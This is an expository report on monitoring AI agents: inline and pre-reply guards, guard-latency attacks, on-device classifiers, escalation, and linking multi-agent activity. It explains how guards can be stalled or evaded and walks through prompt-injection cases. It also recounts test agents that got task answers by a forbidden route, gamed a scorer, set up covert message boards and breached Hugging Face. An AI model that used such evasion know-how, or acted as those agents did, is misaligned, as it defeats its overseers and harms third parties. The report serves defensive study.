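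Another method is to check once, just before the agent delivers its final reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* recommends this for two reasons. A long task may contain dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and the delay from checking each one would add up. Agent frameworks also let outside software intervene at different points, but the common ones all allow it before the reply. The guard collects the full record of the task as it runs and judges it all at once, so it can also detect patterns that no single step reveals.

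A single check is not always faster than several. In the paper's timings, one check by the larger AgentDoG guard on the ClawSafety cases takes about 8.8 seconds, as long as 15 StepGuard checks, while an AgentDojo task needs only about four StepGuard checks. Slower hardware accounts for part of this difference. The AgentDoG guard writes about 409 tokens for its verdict, fewer than StepGuard writes in three checks. On equal hardware, the single check would probably be faster in all but the shortest tasks, although it also has a longer record to read.

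The method cannot prevent anything that happens before the reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this and tests the guard mainly on cases where the final reply does the harm, for example by revealing private content. One of its three test sets, CIK-Bench, originally contained many attacks that did their damage earlier, through outside systems. Removing them left only 35 cases, on which the larger guard reduced harmful replies from 33 to 15.

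These results therefore don't cover the installation in the poisoned-file example. By the time the agent is ready to report that it has fixed the bug, the unapproved package is already on the laptop and may have sent a password file elsewhere. The check before the reply can only review the installation after it has happened, though sooner than most later reviews would.

Reviewing an action after the agent takes it adds nothing to the task's running time, but any harm can continue until someone reads the result and responds. This suits actions that a company can undo, such as a change to a draft document. A harness could also run the review in the background and make the agent wait for it only before an irreversible step, such as a payment. The agent would then wait only once or twice in a task.

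Checking early can also save time. In household tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision could check either the instruction or the finished plan. When its text-only version stopped an attack at the instruction, the task ended in 2 to 6 percent of the time it took without a guard. When it stopped an attack at the plan, the task took 30 to 88 percent of that time, because the agent had already done its planning. But a check on the instruction can't catch planted text that the agent reads later.

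### Time limits and deliberate delay

An inline check needs a time limit because an agent can't wait forever. The limit determines how many checks time out before returning a verdict. At 30 requests a second, Uber's P99 was about 100 milliseconds. If a guard with those timings had a limit of 100 milliseconds, about one check in a hundred would time out, or 18 a minute. A system that fails open would allow those 18 actions unchecked. One that fails closed, as Claude Code's classifier does after a timeout, would block them, though nearly all would be harmless.

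Uber's guard rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before the accelerator processes it, so that a few very long requests don't delay the others. This affects 2.1 percent of its traffic. That is a modest loss for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent's history can exceed 4,096 tokens after it reads a single file.

An attacker who can slow the guard down can choose which actions go unexamined. A 1 percent gap that a company might accept if slow checks occurred at random is therefore more dangerous. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads can make a reasoning guard write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. The effect appeared in eight leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. If time grew in proportion, a check that normally takes 0.6 seconds would take about 8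 to 38 seconds.

They also tried the attack on complete agent systems. At its worst, it multiplied the delay by 18 for an agent that operates a desktop, by about 36 for a coding agent, by 131 for a web agent and by 148 for a system of several cooperating agents. These figures are peaks, not averages.

If the guard runs on the laptop, only the agent that read the text gets stuck. When many agents share a central guard, the other agents' requests also wait behind the inflated one. Zhou and colleagues found that one poisoned document could use up the shared guard's capacity and leave too little for the other agents. A company can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own allowance of the guard's time. The agent that read the document would still be stuck, but the others should be able to continue.

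Zhou and colleagues tested several defences, and none solved the problem. Filters that screen text before the guard reads it missed the hostile passages. More capable guard models sometimes produced even longer outputs. A strict token cap ends the delay but leaves the guard without a verdict. The attacker can then get past the guard if the system fails open, or stop legitimate work at will if it fails closed.

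A guard that writes only one token, like Uber's, isn't vulnerable to this attack, because it has no analysis to prolong. But it also lacks the written reasoning that helped the small AgentDoG guard catch attempts to extract hidden instructions. For actions that are hard to reverse, a company could keep the reasoning guard, block the action if the guard reaches its limit, and send the case to a person. An attacker could still waste that person's time, but couldn't get the action through just by slowing the guard.

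## Can a monitor small enough for the device judge well enough?

A guard that outputs a single token is fast and hard to stall, and a small one can run on the same laptop as the agent, but its verdicts must also be accurate enough to rely on. Small guards have done better in recent tests than expected for their size, though mostly on attacks that resemble their training data.

### What the device has room for

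Memory is usually the tightest limit. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally take two or four bytes each. A classifier with 142 million parameters needs about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, which most laptops can spare. A guard with eight billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, as much as many laptops have in total. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts that to 4 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Designs that save computation don't necessarily save memory. Uber's guard, for example, uses only a tenth of its parameters at a time, but all 30 billion have to be loaded into memory.

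Small and large guards differ even more in battery use. If one processor core draws 5 watts, a thousand checks by a classifier that takes 39 milliseconds per check would use about a thousandth of a 50-watt-hour battery. Suppose a laptop running a guard of several billion parameters draws 30 watts and writes 20 tokens a second. If the guard writes 195 tokens per check, as StepGuard does, a thousand checks would use about 81 watt-hours, or more than one and a half full batteries.

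Small classifiers also accept only short inputs. The one described in *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. To check a 5,000-token source file, the harness would have to cut it into ten pieces, and a planted instruction split between two pieces might look harmless in both. Overlapping the pieces reduces that risk but requires more checks.

Even with more memory, a monitor on one laptop couldn't determine whether the employee has permission to probe a certain server, or whether a strange web address has also appeared on other machines, unless another system sent it that information.

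### Where written rules work

A written rule needs almost no memory or power and gives the same answer every time. Rules work well when somebody can state in advance what is allowed. For example, an attacker may plant text in an e-mail to make the agent send its reply to a different address. Dingeto and Leeney suggest always addressing the reply to the original message's sender, never to an address taken from the message text. A program can enforce that without understanding the e-mail.

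Rules work badly for tools that can do almost anything. A user who allows every command that starts with "python" has allowed whatever the agent can write in Python. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules covered either all commands or an interpreter such as Python. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, because otherwise its classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands. Attackers can also evade lists of forbidden phrases by rewording their text.

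### A small guard against larger ones

AgentRedBench simulates 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of its 215 scenarios, a user makes an ordinary request and the agent reads text that an attacker has planted. The attacks exploit gaps in the request rather than using blunt commands such as "ignore your instructions". In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update the notes on a customer and e-mail a summary to the account's owner. The attacker has planted a note, written like an audit log entry, that gives a new address for such summaries, and the agent sends the summary there.

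The benchmark has five types of attack. Three put the attacker's link in the agent's reply, change the recipient of a message, or change its content. The other two try to make the agent alter extra fields or use extra tools. These two worked in at most 2 percent of cases, because the user had explicitly told the agent not to do so.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a new attack for each run and had up to five attempts, with feedback after each failure. It also judged the results. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku 92.1 percent of the time on whether harm had occurred. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded at least partly in 32 percent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. These rates are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku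 had already worked.

Dingeto and Leeney's guard, AgentRedGuard, is the classifier with 142 million parameters. It reads each tool's response before the agent does and estimates the probability that the response contains an attack. On one core of an Apple laptop processor, the median check took 39 milliseconds, and 95 percent of checks took 72 milliseconds or less. Dingeto and Leeney trained the guard on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples, then tested it on 133 attacks through four services absent from the training data. It detected 99.2 percent of them. It also flagged none of 110 realistic harmless responses and one of 404 artificial ones.

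The larger guards did far worse. WildGuard, with seven billion parameters, detected 1.5 percent of the same attacks, and Llama Guard 3, with eight billion, detected no more than that. Two small guards also failed, so size alone does not explain AgentRedGuard's advantage. Meta's PromptGuard 2, with 22 million parameters, detected none of the attacks. A classifier from Protect AI, with 184 million, detected 9.8 percent but flagged 13.6 percent of the harmless responses.

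The most likely explanation is the training data. AgentRedGuard was trained almost entirely on attacks hidden in tool responses, and none of the four other guards had been trained on them. Dingeto and Leeney also work for the company that built both the benchmark and AgentRedGuard. But Llama Guard 3 also did worse than the much smaller AgentDoG guard on attempts to extract hidden instructions.

A small model with the right training can beat a large one without it, but among models doing the same job, larger ones still seem to have an advantage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for OpenAI's coding agent and reports that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted.

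### Attacks unlike the training data

AgentRedGuard missed one of the 133 attacks in the main test, but it missed about 10 to 18 percent when the attacks differed from its training data in other ways. Dingeto and Leeney trained three versions of it, each without one of the three successful attack types. These versions detected between 81.7 and 88.6 percent of attacks of the missing type. The original version, trained only on attacks written by Anthropic's models, detected 85.5 percent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90 percent of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. It also detected 88.2 percent of attacks in which text planted in one service was meant to cause harm in another.

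Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier because the attacks share surface features, such as fake audit entries, official-sounding web addresses and links in a certain format. A human attacker who knows this can leave those features out. Their employer, StackOne, has published the model, so an attacker can also download a copy and rewrite an attack until it passes, without alerting anyone. A company that keeps its monitor secret has a similar problem once it installs the monitor on thousands of laptops, because an attacker needs only one copy.

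The test with working agents doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker had no chance to adapt to AgentRedGuard. Dingeto and Leeney took attacks that had worked without the guard and ran the same text again with it switched on. The attack success rate fell from 85.7–87.9 percent to about 11 percent for all three agent models they tested. The rate could be higher in unfamiliar scenarios, because the guard's training examples came from earlier runs of the same scenarios, except those on the four excluded services.

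The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Even with no false positives in a sample of 110, the true rate could be as high as 2.7 percent. At that rate, an organisation whose agents read 10,000 tool responses a day would get 270 false alarms a day.

### Large judges that decide before the action

AgentRedGuard looks for planted text, but an agent can do damage even when there is none. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the action with what the user authorised, which is harder than recognising a suspicious passage.

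Claude Code's auto mode uses a large hosted model for that comparison, in two steps. The model first answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

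| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the real oversteps that the quick answer would have blocked. The 17 percent rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

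In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. So even a classifier far too large to run on a laptop still makes mistakes about what users meant.

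A central judge also needs the right facts from the device. In an early comparison, adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse. Later, Anthropic gave it selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Some of these facts, such as unsaved changes, exist only on the device, so the harness has to collect them and send them to the judge. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode before and after this and other improvements, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

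In Anthropic's test, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the human reviewers it replaces. A research company replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5 percent. All the testers were working on an exercise, so they were probably less careful than they would have been with their own code.

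Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test attacks through planted text. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer attacks on its own, and the corresponding check in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure for auto mode, an 81 percent miss rate in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running software systems. Such requests are harder than everyday work, so this is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in practice. According to the article, many of the risky changes bypassed the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files.

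A provider that runs the judge can also give it the agent's full reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model writes down its intention to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to detect. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, but the company considers separate monitoring of the reasoning a useful addition. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a harmful plan made of innocent-looking actions, while one that doesn't read it can still catch a harmful action when the model conceals its plan.

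OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that keep working towards a user's goals with little supervision. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that they run on their own cloud computers and need the user's explicit consent for sensitive tasks, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. Users can add rules about when a dot must ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before the agent acts. Because the agent runs in the cloud, the laptop's memory and battery don't limit the size of that check. But a sensor on the user's laptop can't observe a remote agent's work, so the customer depends more on OpenAI's controls.

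### Passing doubtful cases to a larger judge

An organisation can use a small local monitor for the clear cases and have it pass the doubtful ones to a large central monitor, which engineers call escalation. Escalation saves computing costs, and most actions avoid waiting for the central monitor. If the local check takes 39 milliseconds, the central one takes two seconds and 5 percent of calls go to both, the average delay is about 0.14 seconds. A lost connection is also less disruptive, because a system that fails closed has to block only the doubtful 5 percent.

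Codex escalates an action based on the access it needs rather than how suspicious it looks. Most commands run inside a sandbox on the user's computer. When Codex wants to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach the internet, a separate agent running GPT-5.4 Thinking judges whether to allow it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed in the sandbox and 720 that went to the judge, which denied seven. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

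The judge denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. It denied 99.3 percent of planted-text attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2 percent when attacks that deleted or altered data were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional attacks it missed too minor to block.

Clever wording might get a command past a classifier, but it can't get one past the sandbox. However, the judge never checks a harmful action that stays within the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend additional monitoring. In the poisoned-file example, Codex's sandbox would normally allow the edit that switches off the security test, as auto mode does, so neither company's large judge would check the edit before it was made.

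The data company Snowflake has a detector that uses two models to examine the record of a whole task. A lightweight model screens every record, and a larger reasoning model examines any it flags, together with information about the employee's role and permissions. Snowflake plans to offer the detector in its AI gateway, so the escalation is from one model to another rather than from a laptop to a server.

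In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions by employees who test the company's security by attacking its systems. The detector initially found risky activity by every one of these employees, but it raised no alerts after taking their permissions into account. A guard on a laptop normally lacks this kind of information.

In a separate trial on about 12,000 tasks by engineers, the detector flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a cloud workspace. The other two engineers were doing ordinary development work that resembled a network scan. Snowflake now processes about 18,000 tasks a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent, or at most 36, which is few enough for people to investigate. But Snowflake doesn't report how often the detector misses misbehavior, so the low flag rate could mean either that agents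 rarely misbehave or that the detector misses them when they do.

### One attack in 10,000 calls

Attacks are rare among tool calls, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents make 10,000 calls, one of which is an attack. A small monitor on the device escalates 5 percent of harmless calls and 90 percent of attacks. A large central judge flags 1 percent of the harmless calls it receives and 95 percent of the attacks. The central judge receives about 500 harmless calls and flags about five. The chance of catching the attack is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent.

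| | Calls the large judge reads | False alerts | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local monitor only | 0 | 500 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Large judge on every call | 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Local monitor, then large judge | about 500 | 5 | 85.5% | 15% |

Escalation cuts the large judge's work by 95 percent and leaves an analyst with about six alerts instead of a hundred or more. But it is less likely to catch the attack than either monitor alone, because both have to flag it.

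The estimate of five false alerts is probably too low. The harmless calls that reach the central judge already looked suspicious, so they are harder to clear than average. In Anthropic's test, the reasoning step blocked 4.7 percent of the harmless calls that the quick answer had flagged. At that rate, the example would produce about 24 false alerts.

A better central judge can't catch attacks that the local monitor fails to escalate, because those attacks never reach it. Even a perfect central judge would leave the overall chance of catching an attack at 90 percent. If the local monitor escalates only 82 percent of attacks of an unfamiliar type, as in AgentRedGuard's weakest result, the overall chance of catching one falls to 78 percent. The organisation can instead make the local monitor more cautious. If it escalated 20 percent of harmless calls and 99 percent of attacks, the overall chance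 would rise to 94 percent, but the central judge would have to check about 2,000 calls and would raise 20 false alerts.

To choose that setting, the organisation has to know how many attacks the local monitor misses. In its trials, Snowflake had three reasoning models review every record, including those the detector had cleared, and sent disagreements to people. That is expensive at scale, and reviewing a random sample finds very little when attacks are this rare. In the example, the local monitor passes one attack in every 100,000 calls, so reviewing 1 percent of the passed calls would find a missed attack about once in ten million calls. The organisation can measure the miss rate much sooner by planting harmless test attacks, provided they include types the local monitor was not trained on.

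## What does a central service see of agents working together?

An organisation can plant test attacks to measure how often its monitor misses a bad action. But an attack can also be spread across several agents, each doing something ordinary. A monitor that judges each agent separately may be right about every one of them and still miss the attack.

### How a harmful task looks harmless in pieces

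Well-run companies have long guarded against a version of this problem by not letting the employee who changes a supplier's bank details also approve payments to that supplier, because someone who could do both could redirect the money. Suppose a company uses three agents, one to update the bank details, one to enter an invoice and one to approve the payment. Each agent's log contains a routine task. If one person wrote all three requests, the safeguard is gone, and the only evidence is that the requests have the same author and concern the same supplier.

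An attacker can split a task across requests in one session, sessions on different days, or several agents or accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the attackers broke the work into discrete tasks, so the model lacked the context to recognise that the requests were malicious when taken together.

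Using many accounts can also hide the scale of an operation. Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts that it calls fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The peak of nearly three million exchanges a day works out to about 860 per account, which a company's busy customer-service agent might also send. An answer collected for training looks like any other answer. The operators controlled their own devices, so a monitor on the endpoint was not an option, and only the provider could link the accounts.

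A monitor can add up many weak signals from the pieces of a divided task if each piece is slightly unusual. But if every piece is as ordinary as the invoice, there are no signals to add up, and the monitor has to read the pieces together.

### The operation against about fifty organisations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to target roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy and government. They took student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

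The operators routinely had a lead agent split the work among many sub-agents, which ran in parallel. They saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. Other agents worked on separate projects at the same time. Thirteen of them ran on a schedule and collected material from websites, including published military and government documents.

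Some of these pieces look much more innocent than others. An agent that downloads public documents could be helping a researcher, and one that looks for flaws in a security product in a laboratory could be testing it for the manufacturer. An agent that copies student records out of a company's storage is harder to mistake for legitimate work. Linking the pieces therefore helps most with the early ones, which look innocent on their own. If a provider can connect the laboratory work to a list of targets, it may be able to act before the theft.

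Anthropic's central monitoring caught the group, and the company banned its accounts, but too late for at least three victims. The company doesn't disclose which signal led it to the operators, how long they had been active, or whether a check on a single request had flagged any of their work earlier. The case shows that a provider can detect such an operation, but not how often or how quickly providers do so.

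Anthropic has since launched a public beta of monitoring across requests for customers with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains that the existing safeguards for these customers screen each request separately, and cites the fifty-organisation case as an example of what such screening can miss. The new system looks for patterns across requests, so somebody has to keep the earlier ones, which reduces privacy somewhat. The article gives no detection rate for either method, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

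### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented case of agents working together, the agents divided up the task themselves, without a human attacker doing it for them. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a practice target by using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks searched for other ways to get a passing score. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages.

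*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free computing credits but no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

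OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they searched Hugging Face for clues about how an automated scorer worked. They had already obtained the answers to their tasks by a forbidden route, and they expected the scorer to read their records and reject those answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

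The investigators read the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, and a single record was often strong evidence of wrongdoing. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators learned other facts only by combining the records and messages.

| | One agent's record | All the records and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The agent and the messages it read | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack |
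| Organisation | A request from an agent with an unfamiliar name | One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active |
| Failed runs | An agent disables its own target or crashes | Some failures were experiments that gave other agents information |
| Progress | One step, such as trying a credential | A path from exposed credentials to control of servers in about two days |
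| Spread | One agent changes its plans | Over 90 percent of 533 established users of the board joined the attack |

The coordinator's influence was especially hard to see from a single record, because agents often passed parts of its assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

OpenAI's monitoring detected parts of this behaviour well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

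The volume of agent activity took the store down on 4 July, and an alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or realise how significant it was. Agents set up a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

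An alert on 19 July about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems led the company to the attack, which had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but nobody had connected it to the activity at OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

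OpenAI held every central position in this case. It provided the model, ran the agents, and controlled the network and the package store. It also had alerts, but staff treated each as a separate problem with one test or piece of software, and no one with the authority to stop the tests understood the whole situation. A central service makes it possible to connect such alerts, but someone still has to connect them and act on the result.

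OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on records of the incident and says that, in preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Both claims are about an attack that OpenAI had already studied, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either tool.

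If the claims are right, a monitor that read one agent at a time could have triggered an alert. Seeing the agents together would still have affected the response, because someone who sees one agent misbehaving may stop only that agent. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Hugging Face also relied on central detection. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security telemetry, and correlations between signals revealed the break-in. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which attributes about 17,600 actions to "the agent", in the singular. Hugging Face inferred that the agent's goal was to steal the test's solutions.

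Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's records, counted hundreds of agents and judged that the stronger motive was to find out how the scorer worked. The victim had good evidence of what happened on its own systems, but little evidence of how the agents had organised the work elsewhere.

### Adding up weak signals

The Hugging Face agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. Suppose instead that each misbehaving agent leaves only slight evidence. A monitor gives every agent a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless agents follow a normal distribution. Misbehaviour raises the average score by half a standard deviation, so the scores of harmless and misbehaving agents largely overlap.

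An organisation that accepts a 0.1 percent false-positive rate has to set the alarm threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average score of harmless agents. A misbehaving agent's score exceeds that threshold about 0.5 percent of the time. A monitor on one laptop that has only that laptop's score can't detect more misbehaviour without raising more false alarms.

A central service that has the scores of 100 agents could raise an alarm whenever any score exceeds the limit. If all 100 agents are misbehaving, this detects them 38 percent of the time. But 100 harmless agents also have 100 chances to set off the alarm, so the group's false-alarm rate rises to 9.5 percent. If the organisation raises the limit until that rate is back to 0.1 percent, the chance of detection falls to about 0.8 percent.

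Adding the scores works far better because random variation partly cancels out. The standard deviation of the total of *n* scores grows only with the square root of *n*. If *k* of the *n* agents misbehave and each of their scores shifts by *d* standard deviations, the total shifts by *dk*/√*n* of its own standard deviations. If 100 agents all misbehave and *d* is 0.5, the total shifts by 0.5 × 100/10 = 5 standard deviations. This is well above the limit of 3.09, so the service detects them 97 percent of the time.

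| Method | Chance of detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Any of 100 agents exceeds the original limit | 38% | 9.5% |
| Any of 100 agents exceeds a stricter limit | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Sum of 100 scores, all 100 taking part | 97% | 0.1% |
| Sum of 100 scores, 5 taking part | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the right 5 scores | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The advantage disappears if only five of the 100 agents take part. Their signal is so small compared with the variation among the other 95 that adding all 100 scores gives a 0.2 percent chance of detection, which is worse than watching one of the five alone. If the service knows which five belong together and adds only their scores, the chance rises to 2.4 percent, which is low because their combined signal is still weak.

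Knowing which agents are working together helps more when each signal is stronger. If misbehaviour shifts each score by two standard deviations instead of half of one, a monitor on a single endpoint detects a misbehaving agent 14 percent of the time. A central service that adds all 100 scores detects the group of five 1.8 percent of the time, but if it adds only the scores of those five agents, it detects the group 92 percent of the time.

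To pool events, sessions or accounts, the service needs linkage, which means knowing in advance which ones belong together. Testing every possible group instead would produce too many false alarms. There are about 75 million ways to choose five agents from 100, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per group would produce about 75,000 false alarms on average.

The numbers from the Hugging Face attack show how much linkage could help detection at that scale. Suppose OpenAI had been running 20,000 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack, and had only this weak score for each. Adding up all 20,000 scores would detect the attack about 27 percent of the time. Adding up only the scores of the 1,200 agents on the message board would almost certainly detect it, even though 500 of those agents did not take part.

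All these figures assume that the scores of harmless agents vary independently. In practice, many agents use the same model and tools, and a software update can make all of them behave oddly at the same time. If the correlation between any two scores is only 0.05, the total for 100 agents varies about 2.4 times as much as it would with no correlation. The false-alarm rate then rises from 0.1 to about 10 percent if the limit stays the same. Adjusting the limit brings the rate back to 0.1 percent but cuts detection from 97 to 15 percent. Before relying on the total, an organisation should therefore measure how its agents' scores vary together during normal work, including on days with updates.

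### Agent identities and trace identifiers

The simplest way to link agents' activity is to give each agent its own identity. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the package store, so the account name alone didn't identify the agent. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads after discovering that agents had gained administrator access.

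An agent's identity should also include the person it works for. In the payment example, three agents with separate identities look like three independent employees unless the record shows who instructed them.

Names that agents choose for themselves are a poor substitute. Wijk and colleagues kept finding the word "PHASEONE" in the messages and at first took it for a phase of a project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned it was an agent's name.

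Stolen credentials can mislead a central service about who is acting. Anthropic describes a month-long campaign that a single activist ran entirely on stolen access keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. A service that groups activity by account would split the activist's requests across several accounts and mix them with those of innocent customers.

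A trace identifier is a random number that links everything that follows from one request. The harness creates it when the request arrives and attaches it to each model call and tool call. When an agent starts a sub-agent, it passes on the identifier and a label for the step that started the sub-agent. The central service can then reconstruct the whole tree of actions, even if they took place on different machines.

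This works well for a company's own agents, because the company controls the harness. An attacker has no reason to supply accurate identifiers, so a model provider has to look for other connections. It might notice that a sub-agent's prompt repeats text that a lead agent wrote a minute earlier, or that sessions on different days load the same list of targets. The saved files that let the fifty-organisation group continue its work could in principle have helped Anthropic connect the group's sessions.

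Trace identifiers would not have linked the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because each agent had started from its own test task and so would have had its own identifier. The agents became a group only when they found the message board.

Records also need accurate times. The records that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The investigators had to estimate the order of events and check their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

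### Graphs of who messages whom

In a message graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents when one reads what the other has written. The graph can show links that nobody planned, and a detector can examine the pattern of lines without first classifying any message as harmful or harmless.

OpenAI's test agents were each supposed to work alone, so the correct graph of their contacts had no lines. A simple rule that raised an alarm at any contact would have been enough, provided that somebody was recording activity in the package store. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

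Most companies that run several agents want them to cooperate, so a detector has to distinguish unusual contact from normal contact. It might look for an agent that suddenly starts sending work to dozens of others, or for messages between agents that have no project in common. A lead agent distributing legitimate work can produce the same pattern. A graph of which agents contact each other is therefore more useful for choosing which agents to examine together than for deciding whether they are doing anything wrong.

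Message boards make the graph harder to interpret because every user can read everything. Joining all 1,200 users of the board to each other would create about 719,000 lines and hide the coordinators. Wijk and colleagues instead traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let the researchers follow assignments from one agent to the next.

Agents can also help each other without exchanging messages. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator access. To catch this, the graph has to include files as well as messages.

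On a single machine, the kernel monitor Agent-Warden marks files written by an agent and any process that later reads them. A shared store could do the same across many machines by recording which agents write and read each item. The detector would have to ignore common software packages, because nearly every agent downloads them and it would otherwise link almost all agents.

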